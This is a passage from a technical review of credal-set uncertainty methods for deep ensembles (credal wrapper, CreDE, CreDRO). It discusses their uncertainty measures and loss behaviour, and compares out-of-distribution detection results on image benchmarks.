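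*Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) contains the further objection that the gap violates monotonicity, the requirement that a larger set must not get a lower score. As stated, this seems mistaken. Adding distributions to a set can only raise its highest entropy and reduce its lowest, so the gap cannot shrink. The real problem is that it may fail to grow, as some intervals for the probability of malignancy show:

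| Interval | Width | Entropy gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| [0.1, 0.5] | 0.4 | 0.368 |
| [0.1, 0.9] | 0.8 | 0.368 |
| [0.4, 0.6] | 0.2 | 0.020 |
| [0, 0.2] | 0.2 | 0.500 |

The second interval is twice as wide as the first but gets the same score. The last two are equally wide, but one scores 25 times as high as the other. An ensemble whose members range from 0.4 to 0.6 would get a very low ignorance score, even though its members recommend different diagnoses.

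The width of the probability interval is the obvious alternative for two classes, and Wang and colleagues use it in their two-class tumour experiment. With more classes, each class has its own interval. Löhr and colleagues average the widths to describe the size of a set, but they explicitly decline to call the average a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

The generalised Hartley measure handles any number of classes in principle. It divides the total probability of 1 into shares, each assigned to the smallest group of classes that the lower probabilities can pin it to, and then adds up

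share × ln(number of classes in the group)

In the three-member example, the lower bounds assign 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 to single classes. These amounts add nothing to the measure because ln 1 = 0. The remaining 0.3 is split equally among the three pairs of classes, so the measure is 0.3 × ln 2 = 0.208 nats. With two classes, the measure is the interval's width times ln 2.

The measure is hard to compute with many classes because the sum covers every possible group of them. *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (2025) describes it as very difficult to apply with more than five or six classes. That limit may be too low, since ten classes form only 1,023 groups, but a hundred classes form about 10³⁰.

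*Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* introduced maximum mean imprecision, which compares upper and lower expected values. In its simplest version, the score is the largest amount by which any event's probability varies across the set, which is 0.2 in the example. González-García and colleagues object that different sets can have the same bounds and therefore the same score. The box and the hull do here, although their entropy gaps differ.

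Their own proposal is half the largest distance between any two distributions in the set. With total variation, the distance they recommend, this also amounts to finding the event whose probability varies most, so it doesn't distinguish the box from the hull either. For a hull, it takes little computation because only the members need to be compared in pairs. Wang and colleagues keep the entropy gap for problems with many classes mainly because earlier credal methods used it, which makes comparison easier.

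### Three ways to get a set from an ensemble

The credal wrapper is the simplest of these methods. In *Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation on Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2024) take an already trained ensemble, form the box from its predictions and use the entropy gap as the score. For datasets with many classes, they save time by keeping the most probable classes and merging the rest into one, which leaves 20 classes for CIFAR-100 and 50 for ImageNet.

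They tested the wrapper on ensembles of five ResNet-50 networks, repeating each experiment 15 times. The table gives the AUROC in per cent for three scores computed from the same predictions:

| Familiar and foreign data | Disagreement | Entropy gap of the box | Entropy of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 89.6 | 93.8 | 94.8 |
| CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet | 86.9 | 88.8 | 88.8 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 73.8 | 80.2 | 78.5 |
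| CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet | 78.8 | 81.0 | 80.8 |
| ImageNet, ImageNet-O | 65.7 | 66.2 | 50.2 |

The entropy gap beats disagreement in every row, by up to 6.4 points. Both scores use the same networks, so the whole gain comes from the choice of score. The last column shows the entropy of the average prediction, which needs no credal set. On CIFAR-10, it does as well as the gap or better. The gap is clearly better only on CIFAR-100 against SVHN and on ImageNet-O, a collection of photographs selected because networks tend to get them wrong.

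As Hofman and colleagues describe it, credal ensembling (Nguyen, Zhang and Destercke, 2025) averages the members' predictions, ranks the members by their distance from that average, drops a chosen fraction, starting with the most distant, and takes the convex hull of the rest. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) uses a fraction of 0.4, which keeps 12 of 20 members. This prevents one badly trained network from inflating the set, but it also discards a lone outlier whose prediction may reflect something the other members missed. Hofman and colleagues keep every member, citing earlier work in which this setting gave the best results.

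Löhr and colleagues treat a model as plausible if its relative likelihood is at least α. A model's likelihood is the product of the probabilities it gives to the correct training labels, and its relative likelihood is this product divided by that of the best model. The credal set contains the predictions of all plausible models.

For example, suppose a fair coin lands heads six times in ten tosses, so the best-fitting chance of heads is 0.6. With α = 0.9, the plausible values run from about 0.53 to 0.67, which excludes the true value of 0.5. With α = 0.5, they run from about 0.41 to 0.77 and include it. Lowering α makes the set more likely to contain the true value, but also less informative.

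Nobody can list all the plausible settings of a large network, so Löhr and colleagues approximate the set with an ensemble. They train one network as well as they can to serve as the reference, then stop training each other member when it reaches its own target between α and 1. Before training, they add a large constant to each member's final-layer output for one class, which differs from member to member. The members therefore initially predict different classes with certainty, and their credal set covers every possible distribution until training shrinks it. Ordinary members start near an even split between the classes, so their initial set is tiny even though they have not been trained.

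The definition gives a sensible result in Young's two-region problem. All training labels come from X = 0, so the likelihood doesn't depend on what a model predicts at X = 1. For a sufficiently flexible network, every prediction there is plausible, so the interval runs from 0 to 1. But a finite ensemble contains only the few models that training reached. How much their predictions differ at X = 1 depends on their initial weights and on how training at X = 0 changed the weights that both regions share.

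This limitation applies to all three methods. The wrapper changes how an ensemble's disagreement is expressed, and credal ensembling also changes which members count, but the disagreement still comes from the random starts. In Young's problem with 10% label noise, the correct interval at X = 1 is [0.1, 0.9], with an entropy gap of 0.368 nats. The collapsed members all output 0.5, so the box and the hull both shrink to a single point and the gap is zero. Wang and colleagues make the same criticism in the CreDRO paper and extend it to relative-likelihood sets. This is a little unfair to Löhr and colleagues, who deliberately choose starting points that are far apart, although those starting points contain no assumption about how future data might differ from the training data.

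### Choosing one class

Sometimes every distribution in a credal set favours the same diagnosis. In the three-member example, the first class has a probability of at least 0.5 throughout the set and the others never exceed 0.3, so the first class is the most probable whichever distribution is right. Wang and colleagues give a harder case, in which three weather forecasters each favour a different outcome. The first gives probabilities of 0.2 for rain, 0.6 for sun and 0.2 for cloud; the second gives 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7; and the third gives 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2.

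A classifier can express ignorance by returning several classes. *Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients* (Corani and Antonucci, 2012) uses a set of priors instead of one. When the most probable class depends on the prior, the classifier returns all the classes that could be the most probable. If it returned "harmless or malignant" for a mole, a doctor could refer the patient to a specialist.

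If the user needs a single probability for each class, the average of the members is the easiest choice. The wrapper paper argues against it because it ignores the bounds, and recommends the intersection probability, which moves every class the same fraction of the way from its lower to its upper bound:

fraction = (1 − sum of lower bounds) / (sum of interval widths)

For the weather, the intervals are [0.1, 0.7], [0.1, 0.6] and [0.2, 0.7], and the fraction is 0.6/1.6 = 0.375. This gives (0.325, 0.2875, 0.3875), close to the average, (0.333, 0.3, 0.367). Taking the midpoints would not work, because they add up to 1.2. Rescaling the lower bounds to add up to 1 would not work either, because in the three-member example it would give the first class 0.714, above its upper bound of 0.7.

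The average and the intersection probability can lead to different decisions. If four members give a mole a 0.35 probability of malignancy and a fifth gives 0.95, the average is 0.47 and the diagnosis is "harmless", but the intersection probability is 0.65 and the diagnosis is "malignant". The intersection probability uses only the lowest and highest values, so a single member can change the diagnosis, whether it has correctly detected a melanoma or was badly trained. In the wrapper experiments, the intersection probability was better calibrated than the average on artificially damaged images.

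That result hasn't settled how to derive a single probability from a credal set. The CreDRO paper, which shares four authors with the wrapper paper, uses the plain average and calls this an open problem.

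## How does a network learn lower probability bounds from its hardest training examples?

The credal sets described so far come from comparing several networks that each output one probability per class, but a single network can also be trained to output a lower and an upper bound for every class. In *Credal Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification*, Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2024) call such a network a credal-set neural network (CreNet) and an ensemble of them a credal deep ensemble (CreDE). They train the upper bounds in the ordinary way and the lower bounds with distributionally robust optimisation. A wide interval is meant to reflect uncertainty about how far later data will differ from the training data.

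### Two outputs for each class

A CreNet differs from an ordinary classifier only in its last layer. For each class i, it outputs a midpoint mᵢ and a half-length hᵢ instead of a single logit, so the logit becomes a range from mᵢ − hᵢ to mᵢ + hᵢ. The softplus function, ln(1 + eˣ), keeps the half-length positive.

Applying softmax separately to the lower and upper ends of these ranges to get probability intervals can make a class's lower probability exceed its upper one. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the lower ends are (−1, 0, 1) and the upper ends are (0, 1, 3), which gives the second class a "lower" probability of 0.245 and an "upper" probability of 0.114. This happens because the third class's upper end is so high that softmax leaves less probability for the others.

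Their solution, the Interval SoftMax, moves one class at a time and keeps the others at their midpoints:

lower bound of class i = exp(mᵢ − hᵢ) / (exp(mᵢ − hᵢ) + sum of exp(mₖ) over the other classes)

upper bound of class i = exp(mᵢ + hᵢ) / (exp(mᵢ + hᵢ) + sum of exp(mₖ) over the other classes)

The second class in the example then gets the interval [0.11, 0.25].

Suppose a mole classifier with three classes outputs m = (2, 0, 0) and h = (1, 0.5, 0.5) for a photograph. The lower bound of class 1 is e¹/(e¹ + 2) = 0.58 and its upper bound is e³/(e³ + 2) = 0.91. Classes 2 and 3 each have a lower bound of 0.07 and an upper bound of 0.16.

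Such intervals always contain at least one probability distribution. If every half-length were zero, the lower and upper bounds would both equal the softmax of the midpoints, which sums to 1. Positive half-lengths can only lower the lower bounds and raise the upper ones, so the lower bounds sum to at most 1 and the upper bounds to at least 1.

Some of the bounds may still be unreachable. Here the other two classes each have a probability between 0.07 and 0.16, so the CreNet narrows the interval for class 1 to [0.67, 0.87] before using it. The resulting credal set has an entropy gap of 0.372 nats.

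The larger last layer adds few weights and little computation. A ResNet-50 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet grows from 25.6 to 27.6 million weights, and the time per image rises from 5.5 to 5.7 milliseconds. Training was much slower, at 74 seconds per pass through CIFAR-10 against 16 for an ordinary network, which Wang and colleagues attribute to their unoptimised training code. This explanation is probably right, because the CreDRO paper by Wang and colleagues reports that training a five-member CreDE took only 8% longer than training an ordinary ensemble.

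### An optimistic bound and a pessimistic bound

The CreNet's loss on a batch has two parts:

loss = average of −ln(upper bound of the correct class) over all examples + average of −ln(lower bound of the correct class) over the hardest fraction δ

The hardest examples are those whose correct class has the smallest lower bound. The default is δ = 0.5.

Wang and colleagues justify each set of bounds by an assumption about later data. The network learns the upper bounds as if later data will follow the training distribution, which encourages optimistic predictions. It learns the lower bounds from the top-δ loss, as if hard cases will be more common. If the two assumptions lead to different probabilities, the interval between them should reflect the network's ignorance of which assumption will hold.

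Cross-entropy is meant for probabilities that sum to one, and neither the lower nor the upper bounds do. It still works when each label names a single class, because it then uses only the probability of that class. There is no agreed way to extend it to labels that are themselves distributions, such as a label recording that 70% of pathologists called a mole malignant. The CreDRO paper by Wang and colleagues lists this among the limitations of CreDE.

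A network could also bring the first part of the loss close to zero by making every half-length enormous, which would push every upper bound towards 1. But this would also push the lower bounds towards 0, making the second part very large. Wang and colleagues rely on this link between the bounds to rule out this useless solution.

### What the loss does to the width

Wang and colleagues' argument above covers what each bound is for, but they don't work out how the loss changes the half-length. The calculation below is not theirs, and its result fits their reasoning poorly.

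For one training example, let h be the half-length of the correct class and let u be the midpoint of the correct class minus the logarithm of the sum of exp(mₖ) over the other classes. A large u means that the network strongly favours the correct class. With the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), the bounds for the correct class are σ(u − h) and σ(u + h). The example's contribution to the loss is then

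if it is among the hardest: −ln σ(u + h) − (1/δ) ln σ(u − h)

if it is not: −ln σ(u + h)

In the first case, the slope of the loss with respect to h is (1/δ)(1 − lower bound) − (1 − upper bound). This is positive whenever δ is below 1, because the lower bound never exceeds the upper bound. The loss therefore falls as h shrinks. In the second case, the slope is −(1 − upper bound), so the loss falls as h grows.

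For the photograph with m = (2, 0, 0), if class 1 is correct and δ = 0.5, the numbers are:

| h | Interval for the correct class | Loss if among the hardest | Loss if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0.79, 0.79] | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | [0.69, 0.86] | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| 1 | [0.58, 0.91] | 1.20 | 0.09 |
| 2 | [0.33, 0.96] | 2.23 | 0.04 |

The loss directly narrows the intervals on hard examples and widens them on easy ones, which is roughly the opposite of what a measure of ignorance should do.

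At δ = 1, every example counts as hard and the slope becomes the upper bound minus the lower bound, so the best half-length is 0 for every example. Wang and colleagues found that the bounds collapsed to single values when they did not select hard examples.

For δ below 1, the widening of easy examples stops by itself. As h grows, the lower bound falls, until the example becomes one of the hardest and the loss starts to narrow its interval again. Take the batch of eight photographs used earlier to explain CVaR, whose losses ranged from 0.05 to 2.4. If the midpoints stay fixed at the values that give those losses and each half-length can take its best value, δ = 0.5 leads to these intervals:

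| Loss at the midpoint | Probability at the midpoint | Best interval for the correct class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | [0.74, 0.99] |
| 0.1 (two photographs) | 0.90 | [0.74, 0.97] |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | [0.74, 0.88] |
| 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 1.2 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2.4 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The loss pushes the network towards giving the widest interval to the photograph it recognises best and zero width to the one it gets most wrong. Training will not reach exactly this result, because a real network can't set each half-length separately and its midpoints also keep changing.

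The two assumptions can also lead to different probabilities without producing an interval. In the earlier example of regular and irregular moles, ERM gave an irregular mole a 0.9 probability of malignancy and CVaR at δ = 0.5 gave it 0.8. By the reasoning behind the CreNet, its interval should run from about 0.8 to 0.9. But minimising the CreNet's loss over the whole population gives malignancy bounds of 0.84 and 0.86, and gives "harmless" the single value 0.15. After trimming, the credal set contains only the distribution (0.85, 0.15), so the CreNet's epistemic uncertainty would be zero, even though the example was designed so that the assumed shift matters. This happens because both bounds depend on the same midpoint, which ends up between 0.8 and 0.9, and because the misleading moles are always among the hardest, so their half-length shrinks to zero.

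The Interval SoftMax also limits what a network can learn about interval width, because an example's loss includes the half-length of its correct class but only the midpoints of the other classes. Photographs of cats therefore never directly train the half-length for "dog". The width of the "dog" interval on a photograph of a cat depends on what the network learned from photographs of dogs.

### Where the width on unfamiliar inputs comes from

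The loss has no term for inputs outside the training data, so any useful interval width on them has to come from generalisation. This could happen if training leaves the half-length h at about 2 for all inputs. A familiar photograph with u = 6 for its most probable class would then get the interval [0.98, 1.00], while an unfamiliar one with u = 0 would get [0.12, 0.88].

The interval is wide in the second case because no class stands out among the midpoints. An ordinary network would also be uncertain there, with a softmax probability of 0.5. To the extent that CreNets work this way, the width of their intervals contains much the same information as the entropy of an ordinary softmax output. It would also share entropy's main weakness, because an unfamiliar photograph with u = 6 gets a narrow interval and a confident wrong answer.

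Young's two-region problem is a clear case of failure. At X = 0 the labels are fair coin tosses, and the loss is lowest when the midpoints are equal and the half-lengths are zero. This gives the interval [0.5, 0.5], which is correct for a fair coin. If the network produces the same outputs at X = 1, its interval there is wrong, because the correct one is [0, 1].

### Averaging the intervals

A CreDE consists of several CreNets that differ only in their seeds. Its lower and upper bounds for each class are the averages of the members' reachable lower and upper bounds, respectively. The averaged intervals always form a non-empty credal set.

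Wang and colleagues reason that differences between seeds are unwanted and that a large enough ensemble should remove their effect, leaving an interval that mainly reflects ignorance about the shift. In an ordinary deep ensemble, by contrast, the whole epistemic score comes from those differences.

If one member of a two-member ensemble gives a mole a probability of malignancy between 0.85 and 0.95 and the other gives 0.05 to 0.15, the averaged interval is [0.45, 0.55]. Its width is the average of the members' widths, so their disagreement does not widen it. The entropy gap is 0.005 nats, while the disagreement formula gives 0.368 nats for two ordinary members that output 0.9 and 0.1. A doctor who looked only at the gap would conclude that the ensemble's estimate of even odds was reliable.

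Taking the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound instead gives [0.05, 0.95], which preserves the disagreement. Wang and colleagues tried this with two to ten members. It made the uncertainty too large on both familiar and unfamiliar images, and its AUROC fluctuated as members were added. Averaging gave steadier uncertainty values and an AUROC that improved as the ensemble grew. They also considered the overlap of the intervals, but this can leave no valid distribution, as with the two members above.

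### The 2024 experiments

For the main experiments, Wang and colleagues trained 15 CreNets with δ = 0.5 and 15 ordinary networks, all with the ResNet-50 architecture. They then drew 15 different ensembles of five from each group. Each network belongs to five of these ensembles on average, so the results are not independent and the reported spreads are probably too small.

The AUROC scores, in per cent, were as follows:

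| Familiar and foreign data | Ordinary ensemble: disagreement | Ordinary ensemble: entropy of the average | CreDE: entropy gap | CreDE: highest entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 89.58 | 94.80 | 96.55 | 95.71 |
| CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet | 86.87 | 88.80 | 88.10 | 89.02 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 73.83 | 78.53 | 78.55 | 79.44 |
| CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet | 78.80 | 80.75 | 82.54 | 83.49 |
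| ImageNet, ImageNet-O | 65.03 | 50.20 | 67.82 | 67.56 |

In the paper's main comparison, CreDE's entropy gap is ahead of the ordinary ensemble's disagreement on every pair of datasets, by between 1.2 and 7.0 points. Most of this lead disappears when CreDE's gap is compared with the entropy of the ordinary ensemble's average prediction. CreDE is 1.8 points ahead on two pairs, level on one and slightly behind on another. The difference remains large only on ImageNet-O.

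The credal wrapper from the previous section is another useful comparison because it computes the same entropy gap from ordinary networks. It scored higher than CreDE on CIFAR-10 against Tiny-ImageNet (88.8) and on CIFAR-100 against SVHN (80.2), but 1.5 to 2.8 points lower on the other three pairs. Training networks to output bounds therefore gave a modest, uneven gain over forming bounds after training.

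The CreNets also received more training in some comparisons. On ImageNet, all networks started from a pre-trained ResNet-50. The ordinary networks trained for three more passes through the data, and the CreNets for five passes with a learning rate ten times as high, because they had a new last layer to learn. The ordinary networks probably stayed very close to their common starting point, so their predictions would differ little.

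The same problem affects the result for ViT Base, a transformer for images. CreDE scored 88.57% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, compared with 77.71% for the ordinary ensemble's disagreement, but its members had trained for 40 passes and the ordinary ones for 25. The VGG16 comparison is fairer because both kinds of network trained for 20 passes. CreDE scored 87.68% against SVHN and 82.56% against Tiny-ImageNet, while the ordinary ensemble's disagreement scored 82.19% and 78.58%. The entropy of the ordinary ensemble's average prediction did better, at 84.50% and 79.40%, but was still about three points below CreDE on both datasets.

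Wang and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 images at their original 32 by 32 pixels, instead of enlarging them to 224 by 224. CreDE again beat disagreement on SVHN, by 79.14% to 73.53%, and also beat dropout and two types of Bayesian neural network. But both ensembles scored at least 16 points lower than in the main experiment, so the image size and training recipe mattered more than the choice of ensemble.

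CreDE's advantage on the CIFAR pairs also holds when the generalised Hartley measure replaces the entropy gap. With this measure, CreDE scored 96.72% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and did slightly better than with the gap on the other CIFAR pairs too. Its score fell to 63.46% on ImageNet-O, below the score from the ordinary ensemble's disagreement, because the calculation had to merge 1,000 classes into ten. For ten classes without merging, the measure took 17 milliseconds per image, so it is practical for problems with few classes.

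### Accuracy and calibration

A credal set doesn't always single out one class, so Wang and colleagues use two rules to choose one. The cautious rule picks the class with the highest lower bound, and the optimistic rule the class with the highest upper bound. If three classes have probability intervals of [0.35, 0.45], [0.2, 0.5] and [0.1, 0.4], the cautious rule picks the first class and the optimistic rule the second.

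| | Ordinary ensemble | CreDE, cautious rule | CreDE, optimistic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | 93.32 | 93.75 | 93.74 |
| Accuracy on CIFAR-100 (%) | 75.80 | 79.54 | 79.65 |
| Accuracy on ImageNet (%) | 77.92 | 78.41 | 78.51 |
| Calibration error on CIFAR-10 | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.011 |
| Calibration error on CIFAR-100 | 0.039 | 0.037 | 0.027 |
| Calibration error on ImageNet | 0.242 | 0.593 | 0.169 |

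The two rules were almost equally accurate. Accuracy rose by about half a point on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and by nearly four points on CIFAR-100. Gillis and Trappenberg summarise the results a little more cautiously than the paper does. They say that CreDE detects unfamiliar inputs better and performs comparably on familiar ones.

The cautious rule's calibration error on ImageNet is high, at 0.593. The rule uses the lower bound of the chosen class as its confidence in a prediction, a choice that Wang and colleagues suggest is simply conservative. If the lower bounds fell short of the accuracy throughout, they must have averaged only about 19%, although the ensemble classified 78% of the images correctly. This doesn't prove that the intervals are wrong, because a lower bound is supposed to be low and calibration error was designed for single probabilities. It does mean that the lower bound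 can't be read as the chance that a prediction is correct.

Checking whether an interval has the right width requires knowing the true probabilities, so Löhr and colleagues use datasets that provide them. They measure coverage, the share of inputs whose true distribution lies inside the predicted credal set, and efficiency, which is 1 minus the average interval width. A method that always predicts [0, 1] has perfect coverage and zero efficiency. None of the 2024 experiments includes such a test.

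Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that CreNets do not guarantee that a future shift will stay within the modelled bounds. They propose adding a guarantee with conformal prediction, which uses separate labelled examples to choose a set of classes that contains the correct one, say, 90% of the time. However, the standard guarantee assumes that the labelled examples and the later inputs come from the same distribution, so it would not hold under the shifts that the bounds are meant to cover.

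A small experiment tested whether the uncertainty scores can be used to choose useful training data. Each ensemble started with 20 labelled handwritten digits from MNIST, then received labels for the five digits it was most uncertain about at a time, up to a total of 150. CreDE, using the entropy gap to measure uncertainty, learned faster than an ordinary ensemble using disagreement. All the digits came from the same source, so the result supports using the entropy gap to choose more data of the same kind but doesn't test it under distribution shift.

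### How much the assumed shift matters

If the width expressed ignorance about the shift, a smaller δ should lead to more uncertainty. Wang and colleagues tested this with CreDEs trained on CIFAR-10. The entropy gaps below are in bits, where complete ignorance about ten classes would be 3.32:

| δ | Average gap, CIFAR-10 | Average gap, SVHN | AUROC, SVHN (%) | AUROC, Tiny-ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
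| 0.5 | 0.356 | 1.609 | 97.44 | 88.28 |
| 0.625 | 0.061 | 0.245 | 97.44 | 89.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.059 | 0.255 | 97.92 | 89.10 |
| 0.875 | 0.057 | 0.259 | 97.95 | 89.18 |
| 0.9375 | 0.022 | 0.161 | 97.42 | 89.85 |
| 0.96875 | 0.022 | 0.157 | 97.51 | 89.24 |

The uncertainty falls as δ rises, as the loss calculation suggests, because the share of each batch pushed directly towards wider intervals falls from 50% to 3%. But it falls very unevenly. Raising δ from 0.5 to 0.625 lowers the cap on an example's weight only from 2 to 1.6, yet the average gap on CIFAR-10 drops to about a sixth of its previous value. At δ = 0.875, networks trained only on animals and vehicles give house numbers an average gap of 0.259 bits, about 8% of complete ignorance. The amount of uncertainty therefore has no fixed relation to the size of the assumed shift.

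The ranking of inputs hardly depends on δ. Even at 0.96875, where no group can grow by more than about 3%, the ensemble detects foreign images about as well as at 0.5. Wang and colleagues present this as robustness and conclude that 0.5 may be too pessimistic for CIFAR-10. This helps users who don't know which δ to choose, but it also makes it harder to attribute the detection to the assumed shift.

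Small differences between rows of this table are not reliable. At δ = 0.5, the AUROC against SVHN is 97.44% here but 96.55% in the main experiment, and this gap is larger than the whole range across δ. The accuracy is the same in both, and the paper does not explain the difference. The area under the precision–recall curve, another measure of detection, is instead lower here, at 93.07% compared with 98.17% in the main experiment.

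### Hard examples without intervals

Wang and colleagues tested whether the emphasis on hard examples could produce the gain without the intervals. They trained ordinary ResNet-50 networks on only the hardest half of each batch, with the same seeds and number of passes as the CreNets.

| | Ordinary ensemble | Ordinary networks, hardest half | CreDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | 93.32 | 91.53 | 93.75 |
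| Accuracy on CIFAR-100 (%) | 75.80 | 68.34 | 79.54 |
| AUROC, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (%) | 89.58 | 87.21 | 96.55 |
| AUROC, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet (%) | 86.87 | 84.58 | 88.10 |
| AUROC, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (%) | 73.83 | 74.38 | 78.55 |
| AUROC, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet (%) | 78.80 | 75.27 | 82.54 |

The AUROC rows use disagreement for the first two ensembles and the entropy gap for CreDE. Training on the hardest half alone made ordinary ensembles less accurate and, on three of the four pairs, worse at detecting foreign images. So DRO at a single δ doesn't by itself explain CreDE's advantage.

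The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the intervals, because a CreNet learns from all examples through its upper bounds and again from the hard ones, while the ordinary networks in the middle column never learned from the easier half of a batch. A better control, which the paper doesn't include, would be an ordinary network trained on the sum of both losses. This is the same as a CreNet with every half-length fixed at zero. If it matched CreDE's accuracy and its entropy detected foreign images equally well, the intervals would be unnecessary for these tasks.

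Every member of a CreDE trains with the same δ and so makes the same assumption about the size of the shift. No member represents the possibility that the shift will be larger or smaller. Wang and colleagues point out in the CreDRO paper that disagreement between the members therefore comes mainly from their random starts, as in an ordinary deep ensemble. Averaging keeps that disagreement out of the interval width, so the epistemic score depends on how each network's half-lengths generalise. This caused a problem in the 2026 tests, where CreDE's intervals on CIFAR-100 were so tight that its entropy gap became hard to compute.

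## What changes when each ensemble member is trained for a different assumed shift?

CreDRO, which Wang and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, gives each network its own δ. The networks are ordinary classifiers that output one probability per class, and the ensemble's uncertainty score comes from the spread of their predictions. Wang and colleagues intend this spread to reflect both randomness in training and ignorance about how far later data will depart from the training data.

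### One ensemble, several values of δ

The developer chooses the number of networks M and the smallest δ, the floor. Network i then trains with

δᵢ = floor + (1 − floor) × (i − 1)/(M − 1)

Network 1 trains at the floor, and network M has δ = 1, which is ordinary training. With five networks, a floor of 0.5 and batches of 128 images, the schedule is:

| Network | δ | Images used per batch | Cap on an image's weight |
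|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 64 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 80 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 96 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 112 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 1 | 128 | 1 |

Each network uses the batch shortcut for CVaR. In every batch, it keeps the highest δᵢ × 128 losses (rounded down) and updates its weights to reduce their average. Each network ranks the images by its own losses, so two networks can learn from different images in the same batch.

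Wang and colleagues set the default floor for δ at 0.5 to avoid the unstable updates that come from using very few images per batch. The floor therefore reflects what is practical to train and isn't evidence that later data will shift only this far. Larger batches might permit a lower floor, since a δ of 0.3 still leaves 153 images in a batch of 512.

They space the values of δ evenly because they have no reason to consider one more plausible than another. But as with the bent coin, whether the spacing is even depends on the scale. The cap on an image's weight rises by 0.14 from network 5 to network 4 but by 0.4 from network 2 to network 1. Equal steps in the cap would require δ values of 1, 0.8, 0.67, 0.57 and 0.5.

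The sets of distributions for these values of δ are nested, so every distribution in the set for δ = 0.75 is also in the set for δ = 0.5. CreDRO therefore trains the networks for shifts of different sizes, but it doesn't assign them different kinds of shift, such as a clinic with more elderly patients for one network and a clinic with fewer for another. Whenever δ is below 1, training gives extra weight to the examples on which the network currently has the highest losses.

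Imprecise learning, proposed by Singh and colleagues in 2024, is an alternative to covering a range of assumptions with a handful of separate networks. Wang and colleagues describe it as considering all degrees of robustness at once by solving a single optimisation problem with infinitely many objectives. CreDRO considers only M degrees, but each network is easy to train, and disagreement between the networks still reflects uncertainty about the right degree.

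### What the interval contains

To score an input, CreDRO forms the box from its networks' predictions and computes the entropy gap.

The earlier example of regular and irregular moles shows what this can achieve when training works perfectly. The moles with a misleading appearance make up 10% of the data, and CVaR can raise their share to 0.1/δ, so the best predicted probability of malignancy for an irregular mole is 1 − 0.1/δ. The five networks output 0.8, 0.84, 0.867, 0.886 and 0.9, giving the interval [0.8, 0.9] and an entropy gap of 0.175 nats.

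Five perfectly trained ordinary networks would all output 0.9, with no gap between them, and the CreNet had no gap in this example either. CreDRO does produce the interval required by the reasoning behind the CreNet. Only the smallest and largest values of δ determine the interval's width, so the three intermediate networks do not affect it here.

This interval shows how much the best hedge changes with the assumed size of the shift. It does not cover every probability that could be correct under the assumed shifts. For example, the set at δ = 0.5 includes the clinic where only one mole in a hundred is malignant, and the correct probability for an irregular mole there is about 8%, far below the interval.

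Hedging also moves the output away from the true probabilities when there is no shift. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) proves this for CVaR whenever some classes have losses above the threshold and others don't. In the paper's example, the true probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and only the part of a loss above 0.5 counts, so the best output is about 0.61 and 0.39. At 0.61 the loss on the likely class is already down to 0.5, so raising that probability further would only increase the loss on the unlikely class.

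A CreDRO network trained with a low δ is underconfident by design about ambiguous inputs, so the entropy gap, which is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, can partly depend on noise in the outcome.

### How CreDRO differs from CreDE

Both methods train on the hardest examples in each batch, but they use the result differently:

| | CreDE | CreDRO |
|---|---|---|
| Output of each network | A lower and an upper bound per class | One probability per class |
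| What DRO trains | The lower bounds | The whole network |
| δ within an ensemble | The same for every network | From the floor up to 1 |
| How the ensemble forms an interval | Averages the networks' bounds | Takes the lowest and highest predictions |
| Labels that cross-entropy can use | A single class | A single class or a distribution |

Because its networks are ordinary classifiers, CreDRO needs no new last layer.

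How each method forms its interval probably matters most to a user. CreDRO's interval shows disagreement between networks that CreDE's averaging can hide, but a single badly trained network can widen every CreDRO interval. Wang and colleagues rejected this way of combining networks for CreDE, but it is the only source of interval width in CreDRO.

### Detecting foreign images

For the main test, Wang and colleagues trained ensembles of 20 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, with a floor of 0.5 and 200 passes through the data, and repeated the experiment three times. The foreign images came from SVHN (house numbers), Places365 (scenes), CIFAR-100 (a hundred other classes), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and ImageNet. They retrained the rival methods with the published code of the relative-likelihood study. For relative likelihood and credal ensembling, they reported the setting that gave the best results,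 which favours those rivals. The AUROC scores, in per cent, were:

| Method | SVHN | Places365 | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble, disagreement | 94.8 | 90.0 | 90.6 | 92.9 | 88.9 |
| Credal wrapper | 95.7 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 95.2 | 89.0 |
| Relative likelihood | 94.8 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 95.7 | 88.9 |
| Credal ensembling | 95.5 | 91.3 | 91.4 | 94.9 | 88.8 |
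| CreDE | 94.3 | 91.8 | 91.2 | 95.1 | 88.4 |
| CreDRO | 97.4 | 92.7 | 92.5 | 96.4 | 91.1 |

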